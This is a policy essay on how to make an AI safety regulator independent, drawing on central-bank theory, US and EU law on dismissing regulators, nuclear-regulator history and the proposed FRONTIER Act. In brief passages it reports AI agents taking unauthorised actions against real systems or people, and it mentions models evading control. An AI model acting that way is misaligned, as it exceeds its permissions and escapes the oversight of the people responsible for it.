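In his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out seven tests, all of which an agency should pass before a democracy shields it from everyday politics. Tucker argues that technical difficulty alone does not justify independence, because experts can advise elected politicians and leave the decision to them. A 2018 review of the book in *The American Interest* calls the tests demanding. An AI safety regulator with broad powers to license and stop models would struggle to pass several of them.

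The legislature must first be able to specify the goal. A central bank can aim for 2% inflation, and anybody can look up the result, but there is no agreed measure of AI safety. For financial stability, Tucker suggests limiting how often a severe crisis should occur, and a legislature could likewise cap the yearly chance of an AI disaster. But it would be hard to tell from experience whether the regulator had kept to the cap. If the law allowed a yearly risk of one in a thousand and the regulator let it rise to one in a hundred, the country would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster.

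For an agency to be independent of politicians, society's preferences must be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. An AI disaster would be a major cost, but people have not settled how much risk to accept in return for AI's benefits. Tucker (2023) uses this test in *Unelected Power*, a set of lecture slides, to contrast environmental policy with financial stability. AI currently looks more like environmental policy, where most people want protection but disagree about what to give up for it.

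The argument from central banks also requires a commitment problem, and here AI does resemble monetary policy. A new model can bring investment and useful products within months, while the harm may come after the next election. A government may promise to block any model that fails its safety tests, but once a company has spent billions on a model, ministers may prefer to waive a failed test. Developers who expect a waiver will spend less on safety beforehand, much as workers who expect inflation demand higher wages. Ministers might also promise light regulation to attract investment, then respond to a public scandal by stopping a model that met every rule. An independent regulator could make both promises more believable.

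This reasoning assumes that ministers want to be able to keep their promises. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet show in a formal model that a narrow mandate is credible when policymakers' bias comes from time inconsistency, but not when their preferences differ from society's. If ministers really put growth above safety, they will probably weaken the regulator as soon as it gets in the way.

Tucker next requires that the agency's tools be likely to work and that outside experts be able to judge them. Central bankers know roughly how interest rates affect prices. AI testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder. However, universities and independent research groups have people who could assess the regulator's work, so AI regulation partly meets this requirement.

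A broad AI regulator most clearly fails the requirement that an agency should not make big choices about who gains and loses, about society's values or about political power. Central banks do not fully meet it either, since fighting inflation can put some people out of work. But a regulator that licensed every powerful AI model could affect which companies survive, whether anyone may publish a model for free use and how quickly employers replace workers. Tucker thinks Congress delegated too much to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose work is politically contentious, and a broad AI regulator would resemble the bureau more than the Federal Reserve.

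Legislative committees must be able to oversee the agency and, separately, to judge whether the whole scheme works. Money and Banking points out that committees find financial stability harder to follow than interest rates, because much of the information belongs to individual firms. Details of an AI model's weaknesses would be at least as sensitive. Committees could take evidence in private, but they would need their own technical staff to understand it.

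Finally, officials must care enough about public esteem to stick to the goal. A central banker can become famous for ending inflation, but an AI official who prevents a disaster may never be able to prove it, and could earn far more at a company they supervise. If Posen is right, central banks have also had a powerful ally in the financial sector. AI developers have less reason to defend a strict regulator, so it would need allies elsewhere.

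A legislature could fix some of these failures by delegating less. It could decide which dangerous abilities matter and how much of each should trigger extra safeguards, then have an independent body test the models and publish the results. Politicians would keep the decisions about jobs, competition and acceptable risk. Outsiders could check whether this narrower body was meeting its goal, and it would protect unwelcome test results, which ministers have most reason to interfere with. Tucker adds that a specific objective limits what politicians can achieve through appointments. A new head with different politics would still have to measure the same abilities.

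### The democratic objection

Even an agency with a narrow mandate takes part of government out of voters' direct control. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker observes that people can vote out elected governors who fail but not unelected ones, and that courts cannot fix this. A judge can decide whether an agency has broken the law, but not whether the public wants a different policy.

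The objection holds even if the agency is competent and honest. Suppose a regulator delays a model useful for medical research by two years because of a small chance of catastrophe. Most voters might accept that chance to get treatments sooner. Since the disagreement is about values, no test result could prove them wrong. Yet they could not vote the regulator out. Their representatives might even like the arrangement, because they could blame the regulator for an unpopular decision.

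The economist Milton Friedman asked in 1964 whether a democracy should have an independent monetary authority as a fourth branch of government. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020) answers that a central bank is not a fourth branch, because the legislature can rewrite or withdraw its mandate. This answer works only if repeal is a real possibility, but the commitment argument for independence requires repeal to be difficult. Legislators therefore have to let politicians overrule the agency, but not quietly or on the spur of the moment.

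In Britain, the government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor must write an open letter explaining why. An AI testing body could have a similar duty if a model it had cleared caused serious harm.

Tucker also wants agencies to publish the principles they will follow in using their discretion, and enough data for outsiders to check their forecasts. AI testers could record how likely they think each model is to cause particular kinds of harm, and researchers could later compare those figures with events. Legislators could use the comparison at hearings, since a hearing about a model that has not yet hurt anyone would otherwise rest largely on opinion. Public questioning need not weaken an agency's independence. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead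 to more monetary discipline* reports that reforms had the strongest effect in democracies, where independent central banks must account publicly for their decisions, though democracies also differ from other countries in many other ways.

For the hardest cases, Tucker would have the statute spell out any power to override the agency and require politicians to disclose its use. In extreme economic circumstances, the British Treasury can give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy, but the directions lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. A minister could have a similar power to release an AI model that had failed a test, provided the testers' finding remained public and the minister defended the decision in Parliament. Nixon put much of his pressure on Burns in private, and Burns's diary became public only in 2008. With an open override, Nixon would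 have had to publicly demand easier money before the 1972 election.

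## Who may dismiss the regulator, in American and European law

Nixon could press Burns in private, but he could not lawfully dismiss a Federal Reserve governor for disagreeing with him about interest rates. Burns had removal protection, a rule that lets a president dismiss an official only for stated causes. The usual American wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The rule matters even when a president dismisses nobody, because officials who can lose their jobs at any time have reason to guess what the president wants and do it unasked.

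Since June 2026, American law has probably denied protection from dismissal to the heads of almost every federal agency that regulates private companies. European law requires this protection for some regulators, but not for the office that supervises the most powerful AI models.

### How the American rule came and went

The US Constitution describes how presidents appoint senior officials, but impeachment is the only removal process it describes. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the president from removing a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that presidents must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible.

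Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Roosevelt alleged no misconduct. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously sided with the executor. They concluded that the commission's work resembled that of a legislature and a court and involved no executive power, so Congress could protect its members from such dismissals. Congress later created dozens of similar bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

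The Supreme Court later narrowed the exception. In 1988 it remarked that the FTC's powers, even as they stood in 1935, would now count as executive to some degree. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it ended the removal protection of the bureau's single director. *Collins v. Yellen* extended that ruling to the head of the federal housing finance agency a year later, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. But the main opinion in *Seila Law* suggested that Congress could solve the problem by putting the bureau under several commissioners. Until 2026, an AI agency led by five commissioners with removal protection still looked lawful.

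In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter's case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

### Do elections make a president answerable for a regulator?

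Chief Justice Roberts's argument for the majority runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president.
2. No president can do all the work alone, so subordinates exercise that power on the president's behalf.
3. Subordinates whom the president cannot dismiss could use the power against the president's wishes.
4. Voters would then not know whom to blame. If the president can dismiss subordinates at will, they answer to the president, and the president answers to the voters.

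Roberts took the last step of his argument from Alexander Hamilton, who thought that sharing executive authority among several people conceals their faults. Hamilton's point closely resembles Bovens's problem of many hands. Roberts also doubted that removal protection takes politics out of regulation, because an agency free of the president often becomes more dependent on Congress. He relied for historical support on the First Congress, which debated removal in 1789 and, in his reading, recognised a presidential power that no statute could limit.

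Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that members of Congress in that 1789 debate decided only whether the president could remove officials at all, not whether Congress could set conditions. She accepted that accountability to the president has value, but thought other things did too, including stability and impartial administration. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they chose its chair, filled vacancies and shaped its budget, and its priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. Removal protection kept them from going further and using a commission to punish enemies or reward allies.

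The majority's argument works better for choices about values, such as how much risk to accept from AI, than for a single test result. Voters judge everything a president has done in one vote every four years, and a president in a second term cannot run again. A threat of dismissal may also never become public. If testers soften a finding to keep their jobs, voters will blame the testers for a decision that came from the White House, which is the confusion Roberts wanted to avoid.

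Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given these commissions power to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and the president now controls all of it. A company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation only to face a hostile new rule from another. Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but it may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because the president can veto the bill. Anyone drafting an AI bill should therefore assume that a president they distrust will one day hold the powers in it.

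Companies may also face less predictable rules. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) warns that policy may become more volatile from one administration to the next. AI developers would then find a government's promises to them harder to believe.

Christopher Hanson's dismissal had already shown how vulnerable a safety regulator could be. Hanson, a Democrat, sat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Trump first appointed him in 2020, and President Biden later made him chair and gave him another term, due to end in 2029. In June 2025 the White House dismissed him by email without alleging any of the three causes the statute required, although *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. A spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. Three weeks earlier, Trump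 had ordered the commission to speed up its licensing of reactors. No public evidence ties the dismissal to a particular licence, but it clearly warned the remaining commissioners that they could lose their posts for disagreeing.

Hanson was one of many protected officials whom Trump has dismissed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), there have been dozens since he returned to office, and members of at least eight agencies have sued.

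### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the day they ruled against Slaughter, the justices voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her lawsuit continued. In August 2025 the director of the housing finance agency had accused her of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and tried to dismiss her within a week. No president before him had tried to remove a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

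In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Supreme Court majority held that Trump had not followed the required procedure for dismissing a Federal Reserve governor. A president must first explain the evidence, offer the governor a way to respond and set a deadline for the response, though a written exchange is enough. The majority also held that courts can review whether a president has sufficient cause, and that the cause must be substantial. It did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true, so Trump could try again after following this procedure.

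The government had not disputed that Congress could protect the governors, but Justice Thomas did, and the majority responded by citing history. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders, not the president. Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage the bank's credit. When Congress chartered a second bank in 1816, it let the president appoint only 5 of the 25 directors. The majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to these two banks.

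Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) quotes Justice Barrett's view that the two rulings are in "serious tension". Sotomayor, who voted to keep Cook in office, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the Constitution should tolerate independence for monetary policy alone.

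The Court based the Federal Reserve's exception on institutions from the 1790s and 1810s, not on the commitment problem that monetary policy and AI regulation share, so an AI agency has no obvious claim to a similar one.

### The proposals for an American AI agency

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) calls for a new body, preferably with five members, that could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. He sees a good argument for making it independent of the White House, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the power to do so. The Supreme Court has made clear that writing binding rules and enforcing them against companies are executive tasks, and his commission would do both. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, also favours an independent AI agency, which would face the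 same obstacle if it had similar powers.

*Slaughter* has less effect on two Senate proposals. Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI until a new cabinet agency exists. Presidents have always been able to dismiss cabinet secretaries at will, so *Slaughter* does not weaken his plan. John Thune, the Republican leader, wants an office that could block a model's release. Its head would be free to judge each model only as long as the president approved of the results.

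The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects to all such plans because each puts in charge a federal official whom the president can dismiss at will. Days earlier, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Gadinis proposes that auditors check companies against standards from an independent private board.

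A regulator can be effective even if the president can dismiss its head. The heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration have never had legal protection from dismissal, yet both agencies have stopped companies from selling dangerous products. Statutes still bind both agencies, and courts can overturn their decisions. But Congress can no longer promise that the head of an AI agency will keep the job after refusing a president's request.

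### What can replace removal protection

Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss AI commissioners only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, and the next president could ignore it, but unwritten rules have worked before. The law never expressly protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, yet for decades presidents and judges behaved as if it did. Such a promise makes a dismissal more politically damaging, but this protects commissioners only from presidents who care about the damage, and they have most reason to fear those who don't.

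Dedicated funding survives *Slaughter*, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's right to draw money from the Federal Reserve. Such funding still keeps Congress from underfunding an agency, but it gives little protection against a new head who wants to change the agency's course, as happened at the bureau after 2016. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment. Sunstein also raises, but does not endorse, the possibility of making AI companies pay for his commission. Their money would free the commission from Congress's budget disputes, but its staff might then worry about the fortunes of the companies that paid them.

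Binding decision standards offer more protection. Congress could write into the statute that a model must stay off the market if it gives a stated amount of help with making a biological weapon, and require the agency to publish its test results and reasons. The standard would also bind a newly appointed head, and a court could review whether the evidence supported each decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The standard would be difficult to write because tests for dangerous abilities change quickly, and a vague standard would give the discretion back to an official whom the president can dismiss.

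Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners, or a large majority of them, to approve each decision. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act and the president's party held three seats, the president would have to win over at least one opponent. Dismissing both opponents would leave only three commissioners, too few to act.

Whether that deters a president depends on whether developers need a licence to release a model. If they do, paralysis keeps new models off the market, and a president who wants them released has a reason to leave the opponents in place. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, the president can stop the commission from acting by dismissing two people. The voting rule therefore guards against misuse of the commission's powers, but it protects the public from inaction only under a licensing system.

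The Senate can still reject the president's nominees, including unqualified loyalists, and the prospect of a difficult confirmation vote may discourage a president from dismissing a competent official. But this power ends once a nominee takes office, and an acting head can often run an agency while the post is vacant. The general federal law on acting officials excludes most members of multimember commissions, so their seats usually stay empty until the Senate agrees to fill them. This gives senators more influence over a commission than over an agency with a single head.

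Placing an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve would probably not get around *Slaughter*. The justices anticipated such a move in a footnote in *Cook*, warning that they were not approving new regulatory powers for the central bank that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Licensing chatbots would almost certainly fit that description. The attempt could also do damage by inviting a lawsuit over how far the Federal Reserve can move from its original work and still keep its own protection.

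A body that only tests AI models and reports on them has a better chance than a regulator of being protected from dismissal by the president. In *Slaughter* the majority acknowledged an earlier distinction between enforcing the law and investigating and informing, which may count as assistance to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that this official could not exercise executive power because Congress could remove him. AI testers in a similar office could report that a model had failed a test, even against the president's wishes, but could not order the model off the market.

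Even this design carries legal risk. Sotomayor included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that may lose their independence. A court might also decide that forcing companies to hand over their models is an executive power, since it would act directly on private parties. Without that power, the testers would depend on the companies' goodwill, as British testers do.

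The scientists below the head of an agency have separate protections, which are also uncertain. The majority in *Slaughter* did not say whether its reasoning applies to lower-ranking officials or career staff. Gorsuch pointed out that the administration has already moved to place tens of thousands more posts in a category without ordinary civil-service protections. A president who could not persuade the head of a testing office to change a result might be able to replace the people who ran the test.

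### Europe's stricter rule for some regulators

In Europe, judges have required independence, citing the risk of political pressure. EU law has said since 1995 that data protection authorities must act with "complete independence". Germany nevertheless let its state governments oversee the authorities that supervised private companies. In *Commission v Germany* (case C-518/07, 2010), the German government argued that the phrase meant independence only from those companies. It also argued that democracy required officials to answer to a government that answers to parliament, which is much the same argument Roberts made 16 years later.

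The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both points. The court reasoned that a state government might want access to personal data, or might favour companies that matter to the local economy. It did not require proof of interference, because officials who fear interference may comply in advance. It also did not accept that independence was undemocratic, because an authority can answer directly to parliament and the courts without a minister in between. Parliament can define the authority's powers, help to choose its leaders and require reports from them, while courts check the legality of their decisions.

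In 2014 the Court applied the same reasoning to a dismissal. Hungary had replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. The Court accepted that a country may reorganise its regulators, but held that it must let the person in office finish the term unless the legal grounds for removal apply. Otherwise, a government could dismiss any protected official by renaming the agency.

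The EU's AI Act uses weaker language. Article 70 requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it omits the words "complete independence" and does not list grounds for dismissal. Judges might still read Article 70 strictly, though a government could reply that legislators would have written the stronger rule if they had wanted it. The Act does apply the stronger rule to some of the most sensitive uses. To oversee high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts, countries must choose a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

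### The AI Office and the limits on delegation

The most powerful models have a different supervisor, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal existence. The Act gives the Commission itself the power to demand information, order a model's withdrawal and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The head of the AI Office is a Commission official who takes instructions from superiors. EU staff rules make it difficult to dismiss such an official, but the Commission can move one to another job.

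The EU's AI Office has some protection because it is part of the European Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government, so a French or German minister cannot lawfully order the office to clear a model. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can require an individual commissioner to leave. These rules do not protect the office's staff from pressure by the commissioners themselves, who also negotiate trade deals and want Europe to have successful AI companies.

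In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments under which the office would supervise many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The proposal would reduce the number of national authorities a developer has to deal with. It would also move supervision from authorities that the Act calls independent to an office that answers to commissioners.

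Under the *Meroni* doctrine, the EU cannot simply turn the AI Office into a fully independent agency with broad powers. The doctrine comes from a 1958 case. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court of Justice held that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks, subject to strict review, but not wide discretion, because that would transfer responsibility to people to whom the treaty had not assigned it.

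The Court has since applied it less severely. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, during threats to financial stability. Britain had argued that this gave the regulator too much discretion, but the judges pointed to the conditions in the legislation and the regulator's duty to consult others first. On that reasoning, the EU could create a separate AI agency and let it withdraw a model that failed tests set out in law, but would take a legal risk if it let the agency decide for itself how much danger Europeans should accept.

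## Keeping promotion, testing, enforcement and investigation apart

Protection from dismissal does little to help a regulator whose duties conflict. If a minister tells an agency both to attract AI companies and to police them, its head can neglect the policing and still claim to be doing the job. Separation of functions avoids this by keeping rule-making, testing, enforcement, investigation and judging apart from each other, and usually from industry promotion too.

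Each split guards against a particular problem:

- promotion and enforcement: officials whose ministry counts investment as success have a reason to overlook a hazard that would frighten investors;
- testing and enforcement: a tester who already wants to stop a model may read an ambiguous result as a dangerous one, and developers may hide things from a tester who can fine them;
- rule-making and judging: an official who does both can write a rule with one company in mind and then find that company in breach;
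- enforcement and judging: people who have spent months building a case tend to believe it;
- investigation and regulation: a regulator's own mistake may have contributed to an accident.

Separate offices inside one agency are sometimes enough. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, staff who investigate or prosecute a formal case may not help decide it. But the rule exempts the heads of the agency, so the same commissioners can approve a complaint against a company and later rule on it.

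### Nuclear regulators that also promoted nuclear power

In 1954 the US Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and protecting the public from accidents at them. The AEC's reactor developers controlled the budget for safety research, so its regulatory staff depended on them for answers to awkward questions about safety. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency cooling water never reached the mock reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own scientists questioned its assurances about emergency cooling.

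The chair of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from the reactor developers in 1973, and a year later Congress voted to abolish the commission. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Congress was concerned about safety, but it also wanted more energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. But after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

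Japan's former nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2007 agency officials asked Chubu Electric, a power company, to recruit local people to ask favourable questions at a public meeting about one of its reactors. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, a parliamentary commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and called the accident "man-made". It found that the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity, but the regulator had not made TEPCO fix the problem. The commission blamed collusion between government, regulator and company, and called for a regulator independent of other ministries, politicians and the power companies.

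Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, and the law generally bars its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart.

Japan had promised to separate these functions long before Fukushima. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty, requires "effective separation" between a country's regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan was a party when the treaty took effect in 1996. In 2007, a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged the Japanese regulator effectively independent, though it suggested making this clearer in law. The treaty has no court to enforce Article 8, and visiting reviewers can easily miss undocumented pressure on a regulator.

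These cases show how promotion can weaken enforcement, but not how often it does. Governments tend to reorganise regulators after disasters, so people mostly remember the combined agencies that failed. France's nuclear inspectors reported to ministers, including the industry minister, until 2006, and France had no comparable accident in that time. The Three Mile Island accident happened under a separate regulator, although the AEC had approved the plant's construction. Splitting an agency removes one reason for leniency, but the regulator still needs good inspectors.

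### Can a safety agency become too cautious?

People blame a safety regulator for accidents but seldom for the power stations its rules prevented, so its officials have a reason to delay or refuse applications. President Trump made this charge against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in an executive order of 23 May 2025, accusing it of guarding against the most remote risks without enough regard for the downsides. He noted that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order gives the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and requires it to carry out a wholesale revision of its rules and to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The White House dismissed Commissioner Hanson three weeks later.

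The shortage of new reactors is weak evidence that the NRC is too cautious. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and companies have finished only two of them. Most of the others stalled after approval because of cost and weak demand for electricity. The NRC may still be partly responsible, since complying with its rules is part of the cost.

An AI regulator could develop the same bias. If it held back a model that would have helped doctors, the patients who lost out would never know it. Legislators can correct for this without giving the regulator a promotional role by setting deadlines, requiring written reasons for refusals, and having an outside auditor estimate the harm caused by delays. Telling the regulator itself to consider an industry's economic benefits is riskier, because it brings back part of the conflict of interest that Congress removed in 1974.

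### How governments have divided AI oversight

Most governments have kept AI testing separate from enforcement, but often by giving nobody the power to act on the test results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in places without their own frontier developer, including the European Union, Britain, Japan and India. It leaves out the United States and China. The study counts 144 bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. About four in five existed before they took on AI, and most are ministries, sector regulators, advisory bodies or data protection authorities.

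Only nine of the bodies in the study are dedicated AI regulators, and that count includes five with no enforcement powers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the safety or evaluation institutes in the study has enforcement powers. Eleven jurisdictions have some body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

Nearly half of the 144 bodies have enforcement powers, but most of these are older regulators of other industries. A financial regulator, for example, can discipline a bank for using a model carelessly, but it usually cannot act against the company that trained the model.

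The rules on testing are similarly weak. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 6 were in binding law and 90 allowed self-assessment. Practice can be stricter than the written provisions. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

The AI Office has the opposite problem from the institutes, because it combines too many functions. The European Commission set it up in 2024 with units for research and innovation as well as for safety and compliance. A nuclear regulator organised like this would probably breach the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The office does get some of its testing expertise from outside. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, helps it develop methods for assessing whether people could lose control of a model.

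### Testers who cannot enforce

Britain's AI Security Institute tests what frontier models can do and tries to defeat their safeguards. It also measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Schwab and colleagues point out that no statute sets out the institute's mandate and that, like its American counterpart, CAISI, it depends on developers' agreement.

Both institutes are separate from enforcement, but they belong to departments that promote the AI industry. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wants AI companies to invest in Britain. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and in July 2025 Trump ordered the commerce secretary to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI.

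Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would keep CAISSI out of regulation. He wants Congress to invest heavily in its technical work so that it can supply methods that government and industry both respect, while other officials license and enforce. Under this arrangement, developers have less reason to hide embarrassing results from testers, who cannot punish them, and the public has less cause for suspicion because the testers gain nothing from a ban. Testers may also be more candid. In July 2026 the British institute disclosed 19 cases, over ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions against real systems or people. An agency that had licensed those agents might have been slower to publish.

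The main objection is that a developer can ignore the findings. The British institute cannot make a company change a model, however badly the model performs. Relying on goodwill also gives testers a conflict of interest, because a company may withhold its next model from testers who publish a harsh report. Britain lost access for 17 days in autumn 2026, which showed how easily such an arrangement can be interrupted.

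Legislators could give testers a right of access without the power to punish, and require a separate enforcement body to reply in writing to each serious finding. Testers would no longer need a company's permission, and enforcers could not silently ignore the results. Engineers who now volunteer explanations might become more guarded and provide only what the law requires. The change still seems worthwhile, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer anything.

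### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed American plan for dividing these jobs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

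The bill places developers in three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does.
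- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough.

King supports the bill but points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so avoid the top tier. He would let either condition place a company in that tier. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms may let smaller training runs produce equally dangerous models.

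Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requirement should reduce excessive caution, but it leaves a private organisation to decide how much danger the public should accept in return.

The bill divides the main functions as follows:

| Function | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Writing rules for developers' safety plans | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
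| Licensing verifiers and revoking their licences | Under Secretary |
| Receiving incident reports and ordering extra assessments | Under Secretary |
| Assessing developers | Private auditors and IVOs |
| Issuing emergency orders against a model | Secretary of Commerce |
| Hearing a developer's objections to an order | Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks |
| Seeking penalties in court | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |
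| Reviewing the market for verifiers | Government Accountability Office |

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action in early September. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They may find more support then, since House Democrats have signalled that they will push for new AI regulation (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

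### One appointee in a barely established office

Critics of the FRONTIER Act object that it gives one Commerce appointee a great deal of work. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would fill the post without a Senate vote, although the Senate normally votes on the department's under secretaries. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire specialists, and its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

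The new office would nevertheless have 180 days to write rules for safety plans, for verifiers and for deciding which changes to a model or plan count as significant. American agencies often take more than a year to write a single set of rules. An earlier draft of the legislation gave CAISSI a role in the verification system and, King notes, authorised $100 million a year for it through 2029. The current bill does not mention the center.

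The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rule-making power as narrow. The Under Secretary would not test models, fine developers or issue emergency orders. The appointment is probably lawful, because the Constitution lets Congress authorize department heads to appoint lesser officials. Congress could fund the office through an ordinary spending bill. But the Under Secretary would write the rules for verifiers, license them under those rules and decide when they had broken them. A verifier that reported an unwelcome result would therefore depend on the same official to keep its licence.

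The office is weak, as the critics say, but the concentration of power in the Secretary of Commerce, one level above it, is more worrying. The Secretary would choose the Under Secretary and could also dismiss them, since the bill gives no protection from dismissal. The Secretary could issue an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement and then rule on the developer's objections to it. The Secretary also promotes American AI abroad, much as Japan's trade ministry promoted nuclear power while the ministry's own safety agency regulated it.

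That conflict could easily lead to inaction. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not require the Secretary to reply. The Attorney General could take a developer to court for breaking the rules, but the president can also dismiss the Attorney General. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, so their lawsuits would provide some independent enforcement, although a federal case over the same violations would put a state's case on hold.

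A few amendments would help. Congress could require Senate confirmation of the Under Secretary, give the office a budget, and have someone outside the Secretary's control hear objections to emergency orders. Moving the office out of Commerce would separate it from export promotion, but also from CAISSI's scientists, so Congress would need to guarantee the office access to their work.

### Investigating accidents without punishing anyone

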